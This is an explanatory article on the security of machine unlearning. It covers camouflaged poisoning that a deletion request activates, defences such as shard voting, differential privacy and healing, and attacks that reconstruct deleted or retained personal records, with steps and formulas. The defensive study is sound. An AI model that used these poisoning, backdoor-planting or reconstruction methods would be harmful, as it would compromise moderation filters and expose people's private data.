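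An operator could also filter out highly influential examples before training, so that it never has to remove them from the model. But examples from honest users can be influential too. When Guo and colleagues ranked handwritten digits by their influence, the highest-ranked were oddly shaped 3s and 8s, and the lowest-ranked were typical ones. A filter would therefore tend to discard unusual handwriting, and the model might then recognise it less accurately.

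Keeping the unusual examples but delaying their deletion is unfair in a different way. Guo and colleagues suggest that these examples are hard to remove because the model tends to memorise their details. The people who wait longest could therefore be those whose data the model is most likely to reveal.

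## Limiting how much a deletion can change the model

An attacker can spread deletion requests over many accounts and make planted data look ordinary, so a defence that relies on recognising the attacker will sometimes fail. An operator can instead limit how much any deletion changes the model, whoever requests it. Differential privacy and voting across separately trained models both do this with a mathematical guarantee. Other designs repair the model after a deletion, or keep people's data out of its weights.

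### Voting across shards

Sharded training speeds up deletion, and the vote among its models also limits how much a deletion can change a prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020) calculated this limit in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. A deletion changes only the models whose shards held deleted examples. In the worst case, every affected model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, and each switch narrows the gap by two votes.

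Suppose 100 shard models judge an image, and 61 vote "unsafe" while 39 vote "safe". A deletion that touches ten shards leaves a vote of at least 51 to 49, so the answer stays the same. A deletion that touches eleven could produce a 50–50 tie, and the outcome would then depend on the rule for breaking ties. In general, if the winning class has n votes and another class has m, that class cannot overtake the winner while the number of touched shards is at most

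(n − m − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the other class and 0 if it would not.

Levine and Feizi designed this guarantee against poisoning, where the operator doesn't know how many examples the attacker planted. A deletion request is easier to assess because it lists the examples. Before retraining, the operator can look up which shards hold them and compare the number of shards with the current votes on its test images. It can also ignore affected models that already vote for the runner-up. If a deletion affects 15 shards but only nine of their models voted "unsafe", the worst possible result is 52 to 48.

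The guarantee applies to camouflaged poisoning because it compares the models before and after the deletion, and it holds even if both training sets contain poison. If the filter blocks the target image by a wide enough margin while the camouflage is in place, it will still block the image after camouflage is deleted from a few shards.

The operator won't have the attacker's target image in advance, but can do the same arithmetic when it arrives. If the deletion touched ten shards and the new models vote 61 to 39, the old models would have given the same answer. If they vote 55 to 45, the deletion may have changed the answer, and the platform could send the image to a human moderator.

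*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting also protects predictions on images with a backdoor trigger, if the trigger would not work without the poisoned data. The equivalent condition for a deletion is that the trigger did not work on the old model.

The guarantee holds only if each example's shard depends on that example alone, since otherwise a deletion could move other examples between shards. Levine and Feizi assign each picture to a shard by the sum of its pixel values. If the operator also retrains the models on the untouched shards, it must use the same random seed and order of examples so that those models stay the same.

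### Where the voting guarantee runs out

The guarantee preserves the current answer even if that answer is wrong, and it fails when a deletion reaches too many shards. The camouflage attack on CIFAR-10 used about 300 camouflage pictures. If the operator had scattered them at random over 50 shards, deleting them would affect nearly every shard. Assigning examples to shards by account would help, because 300 pictures from 30 accounts would then affect at most 30 shards. Even so, with 100 shards, the guarantee would cover only answers that won by at least 81 votes to 19.

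Adding shards raises the maximum number of changes the vote can withstand, but leaves each model with less training data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column shows how many added or deleted examples the vote could withstand while guaranteeing correct answers on half the test images.

| Dataset | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
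| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

On CIFAR-10, the vote loses a lot of accuracy to protect against a few deletions. With 1,000 shards, it classified fewer than half of the images correctly even before any deletions.

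*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no defence could do much better than voting. Suppose the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to answer a question correctly. If the conjecture is right, no defence can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N, and voting comes within a constant factor of that limit. Voting should therefore work best for easy tasks with plenty of data.

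Some data also lose much of their value when split. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) tested models that learn from the links between items, such as citations between papers. When simple partitioning divided the links among more than about 30 models, the models' combined vote was less accurate than an ordinary neural network that ignored the links. The paper's method restored accuracy to 70 to 80 per cent in most cases.

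### Getting more from the vote

A simple majority vote does not use the models that chose neither of the two leading classes. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) added a second round in which every model votes for whichever of those two classes it scores higher. This usually widens the gap in votes between them. With one network per shard, the run-off raised the share of CIFAR-10 images with a guaranteed correct answer by at most about three percentage points.

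Training several networks on each shard and averaging their scores before the vote made a much larger difference. With 32 networks on each of 50 shards, followed by a run-off, Rezaei and colleagues guaranteed correct answers on 47.6 per cent of images after up to 20 changes. Finite Aggregation, an earlier method that uses overlapping shards, reached 19.9 per cent with the same number of networks. Most of this improvement came from the averaging, since the run-off again added less than four percentage points. But the operator has to train 1,600 networks, and retrain 32 of them for every shard that a deletion affects.

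Sharing features learned from unlabelled pictures can also strengthen the shard models. Levine and Feizi trained one network to extract features from all the pictures and divided only the labels among the shards. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 shards rose to 90.9 per cent. The method's guarantee covers changed labels but not deletions, because deleting a picture also affects the shared features. An operator could avoid this problem by taking the features from a network trained on data that nobody will ask it to delete.

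These guarantees assume that a single changed example can make a shard model give any answer, which is usually too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculated how many changed labels each model could withstand, in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. On CIFAR-10, this guaranteed that ten shards could withstand up to 26.5 per cent more label changes than 1,000 shards could under the old assumption. Their exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks and covers only changed labels. A similar method for deletions would let operators use far fewer shards and lose less accuracy.

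### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a deletion can change the probability of any outcome. DP-SGD, the most common way to train a neural network with this guarantee, caps the size of each example's gradient so that no example can dominate a training step. It then adds random noise to each step to hide the influence that remains.

The guarantee compares two datasets that differ by one example. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extended it to a group by changing one example at a time. Let D₀ be the data before a deletion and Dₖ the data after the removal of k examples. A is the private training procedure, and T is any set of possible models. If δ is zero, each removal can multiply the probability of T by at most e^ε, so

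P(A(Dₖ) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(Dₖ₋₁) ∈ T) ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · P(A(D₀) ∈ T)

With ε = 0.1 and k = 20, the probability can rise by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. Suppose T contains the models that would let the politician's picture through, and training on the data before the deletion had a 1 per cent chance of producing one. After the attacker deletes 20 camouflage pictures and the operator retrains with the same procedure, the chance is at most 7.4 per cent. As with voting, the operator doesn't need to know which pictures are poison. A non-zero δ adds at most

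δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

which is about 61δ in this example.

The factor grows exponentially with the size of the group. With ε = 0.1, it is about 148 for 50 examples and about ten trillion for 300. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound has no effect once it exceeds 1. For an outcome that starts with a 1 per cent chance, this happens at 47 deletions if ε is 0.1 and at three if ε is 2.

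Private training can protect a model better than the formal bound guarantees. Ma, Zhu and Hsu found that their attacks did less damage than the theory allows. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 after adding a trigger and a false label to a tenth of the pictures in one class. With ε = 2, the backdoor worked at most 1 per cent of the time, and accuracy was 88.7 per cent, compared with 91.2 per cent for ordinary training. The bound gives no useful guarantee for so many poisoned pictures, so the protection depended on how the cap and the noise affected that attack, and it weakened as the researchers added more poison.

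The loss of accuracy can also be much larger. Geiping and colleagues found that keeping the success rate of their gradient-matching attack below 15 per cent reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 20 per cent. One likely reason for the difference is that Razmi and colleagues trained only the final layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet.

In Razmi and colleagues' comparison, the best defence against heavy poisoning used voting without added noise. They trained 200 "teacher" models on separate parts of the data, then trained a "student" model on the teachers' answers, using only the pictures on which enough teachers agreed. This student had no differential privacy guarantee.

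### Healing a model with substitute examples

Jasiorski and colleagues proposed a repair method called healing, which replaces deleted examples with similar ones:

1. Before training, the operator sets some examples aside as a reserve.
2. When a deletion request arrives, the operator carries it out.
3. For each deleted example, the operator looks for the most similar one in the reserve and accepts it if it is similar enough.
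4. The operator briefly trains the updated model on the substitutes, usually together with the remaining data.
5. The operator removes the used substitutes from the reserve.

A stricter version finds a "twin" for each training example in advance, which takes much more data. Jasiorski and colleagues suggest using it only for examples that are especially important or likely to attract deletion requests.

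In the main tests, they held back 30 per cent of the training data and deleted 25 images from one class. They used two approximate methods: Fisher unlearning, which adds noise to the weights, and an update based on influence functions. They then compared further training on the remaining data alone with further training that included twins. The table shows the best accuracy they reached with the longer of two training periods.

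| Dataset | Unlearning method | After unlearning | After healing | Best training data | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Fisher | 84.4% | 99.0% | With twins | 98.9% |
| Handwritten digits | Influence | 90.2% | 99.0% | With twins | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fisher | 66.8% | 91.4% | With twins | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence | 80.3% | 91.2% | Remaining data only | 91.0% |
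| Animal faces | Fisher | 96.9% | 99.7% | With twins | 99.4% |
| Animal faces | Influence | 91.7% | 99.7% | Remaining data only | 99.4% |

The models recovered fully, but much of the recovery came from the extra training. In two of the six cases, the remaining data worked better without substitutes.

In a harder test, the researchers used the model's output scores to pick 25 worst-case digits for removal. After the influence method removed them, the model's accuracy was 11.7 per cent. One pass of training raised this to 74.7 per cent with twins and 65.7 per cent with random substitutes. After five passes, accuracy was 87.7 per cent with twins and 92.7 per cent with random substitutes, both well below the 98.7 per cent from full retraining.

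Holding back a reserve also lowers accuracy. The same type of network scored 95.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 when trained on the full dataset, but 91.5 per cent when trained without the reserve. Jasiorski and colleagues conclude that healing helps especially with exact unlearning, although they tested healing only with the two approximate methods.

The healing experiments measured overall accuracy and did not test healing against poisoning or backdoors. Camouflaged poisoning barely lowers accuracy, so healing would have little to repair, and the poison would still be in the remaining data. An attacker might also have contributed some of the reserve.

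Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge that the substitutes reintroduce some properties of the deleted data. This may be harmless when one picture of a deer replaces another, but using another photograph of the person who requested the deletion would defeat the purpose of the request. The operator should therefore exclude the requester's other data from the reserve.

### Keeping personal data out of the weights

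An operator can avoid many of these problems by not training the main model on data that people may later ask to have deleted. A chatbot, for example, can keep such data in a separate searchable store and look up relevant documents when it answers a question. To honour a deletion request, the operator removes the document and updates the search index. The model's weights stay the same, so the deletion cannot activate a backdoor in them. This works only if the operator never trains the model on the store or on conversations that quote from it.

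An attacker could still target the store by planting a false document together with several that correct it, then having the corrections deleted. The false document would then influence answers immediately, giving the attacker more control over timing than they would have with a model that needs retraining.

Voting can also protect systems that retrieve documents. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) describes an earlier defence in which the model answers from each retrieved document separately and the system combines the answers. If a system retrieves ten documents and takes the majority answer, each deletion removes at most one of them and lets in one replacement, so it changes at most one vote, as with shards. An answer that wins by eight votes to two would survive any two deletions.

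For data that the model has to learn from, the operator can train a small removable component for each user and leave the shared model unchanged. To delete a user's data, the operator discards that component or retrains it without the deleted examples. An attacker's request would affect only the attacker's own component. This method suits personal features, such as a writing assistant that learns someone's style, but not a moderation filter, which has to apply what it learns from some users' pictures to everyone else's.

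Both designs need a shared model that is unaffected by deletion requests. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2023) discusses an unlearning method that relies on a large, permanent dataset for the initial training, and warns that operators cannot always assume they have one. Public web text contains personal data, so people can still ask for the deletion of text that the shared model learned from, even if the operator keeps users' uploads out of the weights.

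### Options for large language models

A searchable store is the most practical of these options for a large language model, because many chatbots already use one. Adapters are also practical. These small add-on components adjust a model's behaviour without changing its original weights.

Ghitu and Wicker used adapters to apply voting to language models. They divided 50,000 examples of a model calling software tools into 500 shards and trained an adapter on each, on top of a shared model with about a billion weights. Training all 500 took less than two hours on one graphics processor, or under 15 seconds each, so retraining the few that a deletion affects would be quick. The combined system chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model without adapters. In the median case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 training examples to make it call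 a different valid tool.

The drawback is that the system is slow, taking 150 seconds per answer when the 500 versions ran one after another, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running them in parallel would remove most of the delay but require much more hardware. Adapting only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54 per cent and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

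Longer text is harder to protect because changing one word can change everything after it. In tests with 20 shards and models of 1 to 4 billion weights, a simple vote guaranteed only about the first six tokens of an answer against any single change to the training data. Voting was more effective against an actual attack that altered a tenth of the data, cutting its success rate from as much as 49 per cent to below 6 per cent. All these results concern fine-tuning data, and a developer would have to train many complete language models, each on a fraction of the text, to protect the initial training data in the same way.

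Differential privacy can cover the initial training data, but the guarantee is weak for groups of examples and the model loses much of its ability. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) has a billion weights and was, at its release, the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its ε is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Deleting one sequence can therefore multiply an outcome's probability by up to 7.4, the same limit as for deleting 20 examples when ε is 0.1. For 20 sequences, the bound is too loose to be useful. Google's researchers detected no memorised training text in the model, but it scored 11.2 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8 per cent for a similar model trained without privacy. They describe it as about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

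Private training also makes language models state more falsehoods, according to Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on Wikipedia articles and checked the claims in the articles it then wrote. On AI topics that were new to the model, 37.7 per cent of its claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8 per cent with ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent with ε = 8. The noise did not noticeably damage what the model had learned before fine-tuning. The loss was greater when developers had used differential privacy from the start, as with VaultGemma.

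## Preventing deletions from revealing other people's data

A correct deletion can reveal personal data, because anyone who saw the earlier result can compare it with the new one. Suppose a company publishes the total salary of its staff as 412,000 euros. Alice then asks the company to delete her record, and the new total is 371,000 euros. Anyone who saw both totals can work out that Alice earned 41,000 euros.

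### Identifying deleted records

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, were the first to measure this risk for machine-learning models. Their attacker holds a record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether the operator trained on it and later deleted it. If the model covers patients with one disease, the answer could reveal a diagnosis. The attacker has some similar data and can query the model before and after the deletion, but can't see its weights. The attack has four steps:

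1. Train models on the similar data, then delete one record from each and retrain.
2. Query both versions of each model about the deleted record, and about records that neither version trained on.
3. Train a classifier to tell these two kinds of record apart by the probabilities that the two versions give.
4. Query the operator's old and new models about the record of interest, and run the classifier on their answers.

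The table gives the probability that the attack ranks a deleted record above one the operator never used, so random guessing scores 0.5. The operator trained each model on 5,000 examples, then deleted one example and fully retrained the model.

| Model and data | Comparing both versions | Querying the old version only |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, income data | 0.882 | 0.497 |
| Logistic regression, Insta-NY | 0.983 | 0.490 |
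| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.881 | 0.630 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.719 | 0.548 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.511 | 0.496 |

An attacker who saw only the old version of the decision tree learned nothing, but one who could compare it with the new version learned a great deal. On handwritten digits, comparing the versions worked barely better than guessing. A single deletion also affects a model more when it was trained on 5,000 examples than on millions, so these figures probably overstate the risk for a large model.

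### Reconstructing deleted records

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, went further and recovered a deleted record that the attacker had never seen. In linear regression, the weights before and after the deletion, β⁺ and β⁻, satisfy

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = αx

Here x contains the deleted person's features, α is an unknown number, and the matrix C describes how the features vary together in the training data. The attacker estimates C from public data of the same kind. Linear models often include a constant feature that always equals 1, which lets the attacker work out α. If the calculation produces (82, 4, 2) and the last feature is the constant, dividing by 2 gives the record (41, 2, 1).

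For linear regression, the reconstruction was nearly perfect. The operator had fully retrained the model, so a more thorough deletion would not have helped. This attack requires the model's weights from before and after the deletion, but for some models queries are enough. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, can completely reveal a deleted record to someone who can only query it.

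In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked deep networks by treating the difference between the old and new weights as an estimate of the deleted image's gradient. They then adjusted a dummy image until its gradient pointed the same way, which could show what the deleted image looked like. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the operator deleted only one image and had fine-tuned the model for a single pass through the private data. An attacker who could only query the models could still infer the class of a group of deleted images by finding the class in which the new model had lost the most confidence.

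Language models can leak deleted text in a similar way. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned models on private text and retrained them without a tenth of it. To guess each next word of a deleted passage, their attack combines the probabilities from both versions:

log q = log p_new + w · (log p_old − log p_new)

With w above 1, this exaggerates the difference and favours words to which the old model assigns a higher probability than the new one does. On synthetic medical records, an attacker who knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth recovered 21 per cent of the records exactly, compared with 14 per cent from the old model alone and none from the new model alone. Most of the leak therefore came from the old model's memorisation, and comparing the two models increased the number of records recovered by half.

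Withdrawing the old version doesn't stop every attack. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, 2026) inferred which class an operator had removed by examining only the new model. This matters where a class contains one person's data, as in some face-recognition systems. When the operator had removed one of ten classes, the best attack with access to the weights correctly sorted 98.5 per cent of classes into removed and retained, and the best query-only attack correctly sorted 78 per cent. But an attacker who always answered "retained" would score 90 per cent, so the query-only result is weak evidence of a leak.

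### Exposing people who stay in the data

Deletions can also expose people who never requested one. Cohen and colleagues use the median as a simple example. Suppose five employees earn 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 euros, so the published median is 40,000. If the highest earner's record is deleted and the company takes the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 30,000, a colleague's exact salary.

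Chen and colleagues' attack scored below 0.6 when they used it to identify retained records, but later attacks did better. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who requests the deletion of their own data and queries the model about other people's data, using the versions from before and after the deletion. A model partly memorises its training examples, so its confidence about them stays fairly steady when other data are removed. Its confidence about unfamiliar images shifts more, and the user can use this difference to tell which images are still in the training data.

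Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, trained a classifier to sort images into deleted, retained and never used. It was 95.6 per cent accurate on a set of small photographs when the operator used sharded training. An operator therefore can't rely on sharding for privacy, even though Chen and colleagues had found that it weakened their attack. Fu and colleagues also ran an older attack that queries one version of the model at a time. On CIFAR-10 it recognised 80 per cent of the retained images before the deletion and 91 per cent after full retraining. These figures leave out false alarms, so the attack may just have labelled more images as "used in training", whether or not they were.

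Deletion makes some of the people whose data remains easier to expose, even if nobody compares the model's versions before and after. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), researchers removed the training images most vulnerable to a privacy attack and retrained the model. They expected privacy to improve by a factor of 15, but it improved only by a factor of two because other images became vulnerable.

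Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found the same effect in a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text with real email addresses inserted, prompted it 25,000 times, deleted every address it produced and retrained. The new model produced addresses that the old one had not, and new addresses stopped appearing only after four rounds. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Five models retrained without any deletion produced fewer unique addresses, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the result.

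### Reconstructing almost a whole dataset

Cohen and colleagues proved that a reconstruction attack is possible for certain tasks. The attack starts with a count of the distinct values whose number of occurrences leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Suppose an attacker controls 30 records with the value 7 and wants to know whether anyone else has that value.

| | Records with value 7 | After the attacker deletes two |
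|---|---|---|
| Nobody else has it | 30 (remainder 0) | 28 (remainder 1) |
| One other person has it | 31 (remainder 1) | 29 (remainder 2) |

Before the deletion, the value 7 doesn't count towards the statistic, whether or not the other person is in the dataset. Afterwards, it counts only if they are. The operator could add noise to hide a difference of one, but the attacker can make deletions for many values at once and learn roughly how many people belong to any chosen group. Deleting one more copy of each value resets the remainders, so the attacker can then ask about another group. With approximate answers about enough overlapping groups, the attacker can work out who is in the data.

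This version requires more planted records than it exposes. The final version needs far fewer, because the task itself contains the questions:

1. The dataset contains secret records and some placeholders, which carry no information. The attacker controls the placeholders.
2. The task includes a fixed list of counting questions about the secret records, divided into batches.
3. The operator has to publish approximate answers to one batch, and the number of placeholders determines which one.
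4. The attacker deletes enough placeholders to select the next batch, and the operator recomputes the result.
5. Once the attacker has answers to every batch, a known method reconstructs almost all the secret records.

Moving to the next batch takes 3k deletions, where k is the error allowed in counting the placeholders. With 100 batches and k = 10, the attacker would need 3,000 placeholders. In theory, the number of placeholders can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows, so the attacker's share of the data becomes negligible. The operator can publish any single batch with differential privacy. The leak comes from recomputing the result after each deletion, which full retraining requires.

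The proof shows that such tasks exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary models behave this way. An image classifier, for example, doesn't start answering new questions about its training data when the number of placeholders changes. The attacker must also see a result for every batch, and the reconstruction can fail if the answers are too inaccurate.

Cohen and colleagues also give a more realistic but weaker example, using a clustering method that splits numbers into two groups and publishes each group's average. Deleting a high number can shift the boundary and move another number from the low group to the high one. If the low group shrinks from four numbers averaging 5 to three averaging 4, the number that moved was 20 − 12 = 8. In simulations, the attacker could usually work out the group sizes, and the attack exposed several individual numbers but not the whole dataset.

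### A definition that protects the undeleted

Because full retraining can expose the people who remain, Cohen and colleagues propose a separate condition, which they call "undeleted-safe". Let A(D) be the first published result and y₁, …, y_k the deleted records. The condition requires a simulator, a procedure that doesn't see the remaining data, such that

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, y_k) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, y_k))

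The sign ≈ means the two sides have nearly the same probability distribution. If someone can imitate all the later results knowing only the first result and the deleted records, those later results reveal nothing more about anyone else. Stricter versions let the attacker choose each deletion after seeing the previous result.

A published sum meets the condition, because anyone can subtract the deleted value from the old total. So does a public notice board from which people remove their own messages. Some simple learning methods need only a limited number of sums from the data. An operator can add noise to those sums once and then subtract each deleted record's contribution, and the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions. An exact median fails the condition, but the operator can publish an approximate one calculated from noisy counts.

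The definition does not protect Alice's salary in the opening example. Cohen and colleagues accept this because she can weigh the risk before making her request, whereas her coworkers have no say in it. An operator that ignored every deletion request would also satisfy the definition, so it must be combined with a requirement that deletions take effect. The paper gives no method for deep neural networks.

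### Choosing a defence

No single measure stops all these attacks without a cost.

| Defence | What it blocks or weakens | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing fewer versions | Comparisons between versions; the placeholder attack | Attacks on the new model alone |
| Grouping deletions | Identifying or reconstructing a single record | An attacker who made the other requests in the group |
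| Returning labels without probabilities | Comparisons based on queries | Attacks that use the weights |
| Differential privacy | All of these attacks, if the guarantee is strong and covers every version | Little, but the model may lose much of its accuracy |

An operator can keep intermediate versions of a model private and close access to old ones, but it can't recall weights it has published, and an attacker may have saved the old model's answers. Releasing fewer versions also doesn't protect people whose email addresses the latest model reveals by itself.

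Grouping deletions hides each record among others. On Insta-NY, Chen and colleagues found that deleting ten records together instead of one lowered their attack's score from 0.972 to 0.842. But if an attacker made nine of the ten requests, they could subtract their own records from the change in a published total and still learn Alice's salary. A group should therefore include requests from many unconnected people. Grouping may not protect text, since Wu and colleagues found that the size of the forget set made little difference to their attack.

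Removing detail from the model's outputs helps only if the operator removes nearly all of it. In the same Insta-NY test, publishing only the highest probability left the score at 0.946, while publishing only the label reduced it to 0.546. Chen and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to estimate the missing probabilities by querying the model repeatedly. Fu and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, offered the best balance between privacy and accuracy against their attack.

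Differential privacy lowered the Insta-NY score to 0.524, and Bertran and colleagues recommend it against reconstruction. On language models, however, to limit their attack to roughly what the old model already leaked, Wu and colleagues had to add so much noise that the new model was barely better than before fine-tuning. The guarantee must also cover all the released versions together, since the placeholder attack works even when each result is private by itself. If the operator trains each version separately with differential privacy, the combined guarantee weakens with each release, so the operator still has a reason to release fewer versions.

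## Testing the updated model before release

An updated model can meet every definition of unlearning and still contain an attacker's backdoor, so the operator has to test how it behaves before releasing it. An "audit" can be either an influence audit, which checks whether the deleted data still affect the model, or a behaviour audit, which checks what else the deletion changed. Much of the published work concerns influence audits, but an operator needs a behaviour audit to catch a harmful deletion.

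### Checking that the data's influence is gone

Many influence audits use membership inference to try to tell deleted records from ones the model never saw. A score near 0.5, which is no better than guessing, supposedly shows that the deletion worked.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested this assumption on language models that they had retrained without the deleted records. One correctly retrained model scored 0.257 on a collection of book excerpts. Choosing the comparison books from the same pool as the deleted ones moved the score to 0.523, so the original comparison books had apparently differed in other ways. With the better comparison, an aggressive form of gradient ascent scored 0.501, as if it had worked perfectly, although it had badly damaged the model. Gulati and Wunder therefore also require the update to change the loss mainly on the deleted records and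 leave the model nearly as good as before. On a set of research abstracts, where the score was reliable, none of the approximate settings they tested met all these conditions.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, estimate ε, which limits the difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one. They repeatedly train a model on data that includes a random selection from a pool, unlearn that selection, and guess from the resulting model what the selection contained. The more often they guess correctly, the larger ε must be. The values were very small for methods with a proven guarantee, but often exceeded 50 for gradient ascent and other unproven methods, which means practically no guarantee.

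A compromised model can pass such audits because they treat the fully retrained model as the correct result. In the camouflage attack on the moderation filter, full retraining produces the compromised model, so ε is zero. An influence audit doesn't test for the poison, because nobody asked to delete it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a cryptographic proof that the operator carried out a deletion correctly, but the operator could honestly supply such a proof for the compromised filter.

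Influence audits usually guard against a dishonest provider. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) considers a provider that claims to have removed data and manipulates the evidence. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) show that such a provider can get around existing checks. An operator testing its own model has no reason to fake the results, but it has to consider that the person requesting deletion may be dishonest.

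### Steps in a behaviour audit

No standard procedure exists for this second kind of audit, but an operator can assemble one from established methods:

1. Before any request arrives, choose a fixed set of test cases and a separate list of sensitive ones, such as pictures the filter must never let through.
2. Carry out the deletion on a copy of the model and keep the result private.
3. Train control models, each with a different random deletion of the same size.
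4. Compare the updated model's answers with those of the controls.
5. Scan the updated model for backdoors, even if the old model passed the same scan.
6. Release the updated model in stages, with a way back.

The sensitive list should stay secret, so that an attacker cannot choose a target missing from it. It should also come from sources the operator trusts, since an attacker could otherwise supply some of the test cases.

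The controls show what a deletion of that size does by itself. This matters most with approximate methods, because some of them lower accuracy noticeably even when the request is harmless. If testers compared the updated model only with the old one, they could blame the requester for that loss. If a request mainly covers one class, some controls should delete the same number of examples from that class, because any filter that loses 300 deer pictures may get slightly worse at recognising deer.

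The controls also have to match the updated model in every other respect. Gulati and Wunder trained their models further on 200 new records without deleting anything. On the research abstracts, this changed the loss on the records in question 13 per cent as much as retraining without those records did. An operator that adds new data in the same release should therefore train the controls on that data too.

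Comparing only the labels can miss an attack. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) presents deletion requests that change how confident a model is about an answer but leave the answer the same. The operator can compare the loss on each sensitive case instead, using a measure that *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) applies to deleted data. It requires several models of each kind, trained from different random starting points:

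d′ = (average loss of the updated models − average loss of the controls) / pooled standard deviation

If the loss on a banned picture averages 0.8 for the updated models and 0.2 for the controls, with a standard deviation of 0.1, d′ is 6. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance.

The backdoor scan has to come after the deletion, because camouflage can hide a backdoor from an earlier scan. Scanning only on announced dates is also risky, because an attacker can remove a backdoor through a deletion, as in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, and could do so just before a scan.

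In a staged release, the new model at first handles only a small share of the inputs. This protects better against accidental damage than against a determined attacker. If a new image filter checks a random 5 per cent of uploads, someone who uploads the same banned picture 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of reaching the new filter at least once. The platform can prevent this by running both the old and new filters on every upload and blocking whatever either of them rejects. But it then has to keep using the old filter, which is still influenced by the deleted data.

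### How much retrained models differ anyway

Two models trained on the same data can have almost the same accuracy and still disagree on many individual cases. Churn is the share of cases on which they disagree. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues trained the same type of network ten times on each of several datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.97 per cent with a standard deviation of only 0.11 points, but two models gave different answers on 5.72 per cent of the test images. On ImageNet, they disagreed on 15.22 per cent.

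Most of the unstable answers are on difficult images. On CIFAR-10, churn was about 54 per cent among misclassified images and 2.6 per cent among correctly classified ones. A sensitive case that the old model classified correctly is therefore fairly unlikely to change by chance, but a few in a long list will.

An operator can reduce this variation by giving the updated model and its control the same starting weights and order of examples. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, Bhojanapalli and colleagues eliminated the variation this way on ordinary processors. On graphics processors, which perform calculations in a slightly unpredictable order, 3.7 per cent of the answers still differed.

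Changing the training data adds more variation. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained pairs of classifiers on different random resamples of the same chemistry data. The two classifiers in a pair differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8 per cent of the molecules. A deletion would probably cause smaller differences, since the datasets were small and two resamples shared only about 40 per cent of their examples.

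Prastalo and Jablonka's work also suggests two ways to make an audit more sensitive. The first is to average several models trained on different resamples, which reduced churn by 40 to 54 per cent and would make an unusual change easier to notice. The second is to retrain the model once more to see which predictions are unstable. When they ranked the molecules by how much the two models' predictions differed, the top 30 per cent contained between 58 and 100 per cent of the labels that changed in other retrainings. An operator could send the unstable predictions to human reviewers and concentrate the audit on the normally stable ones.

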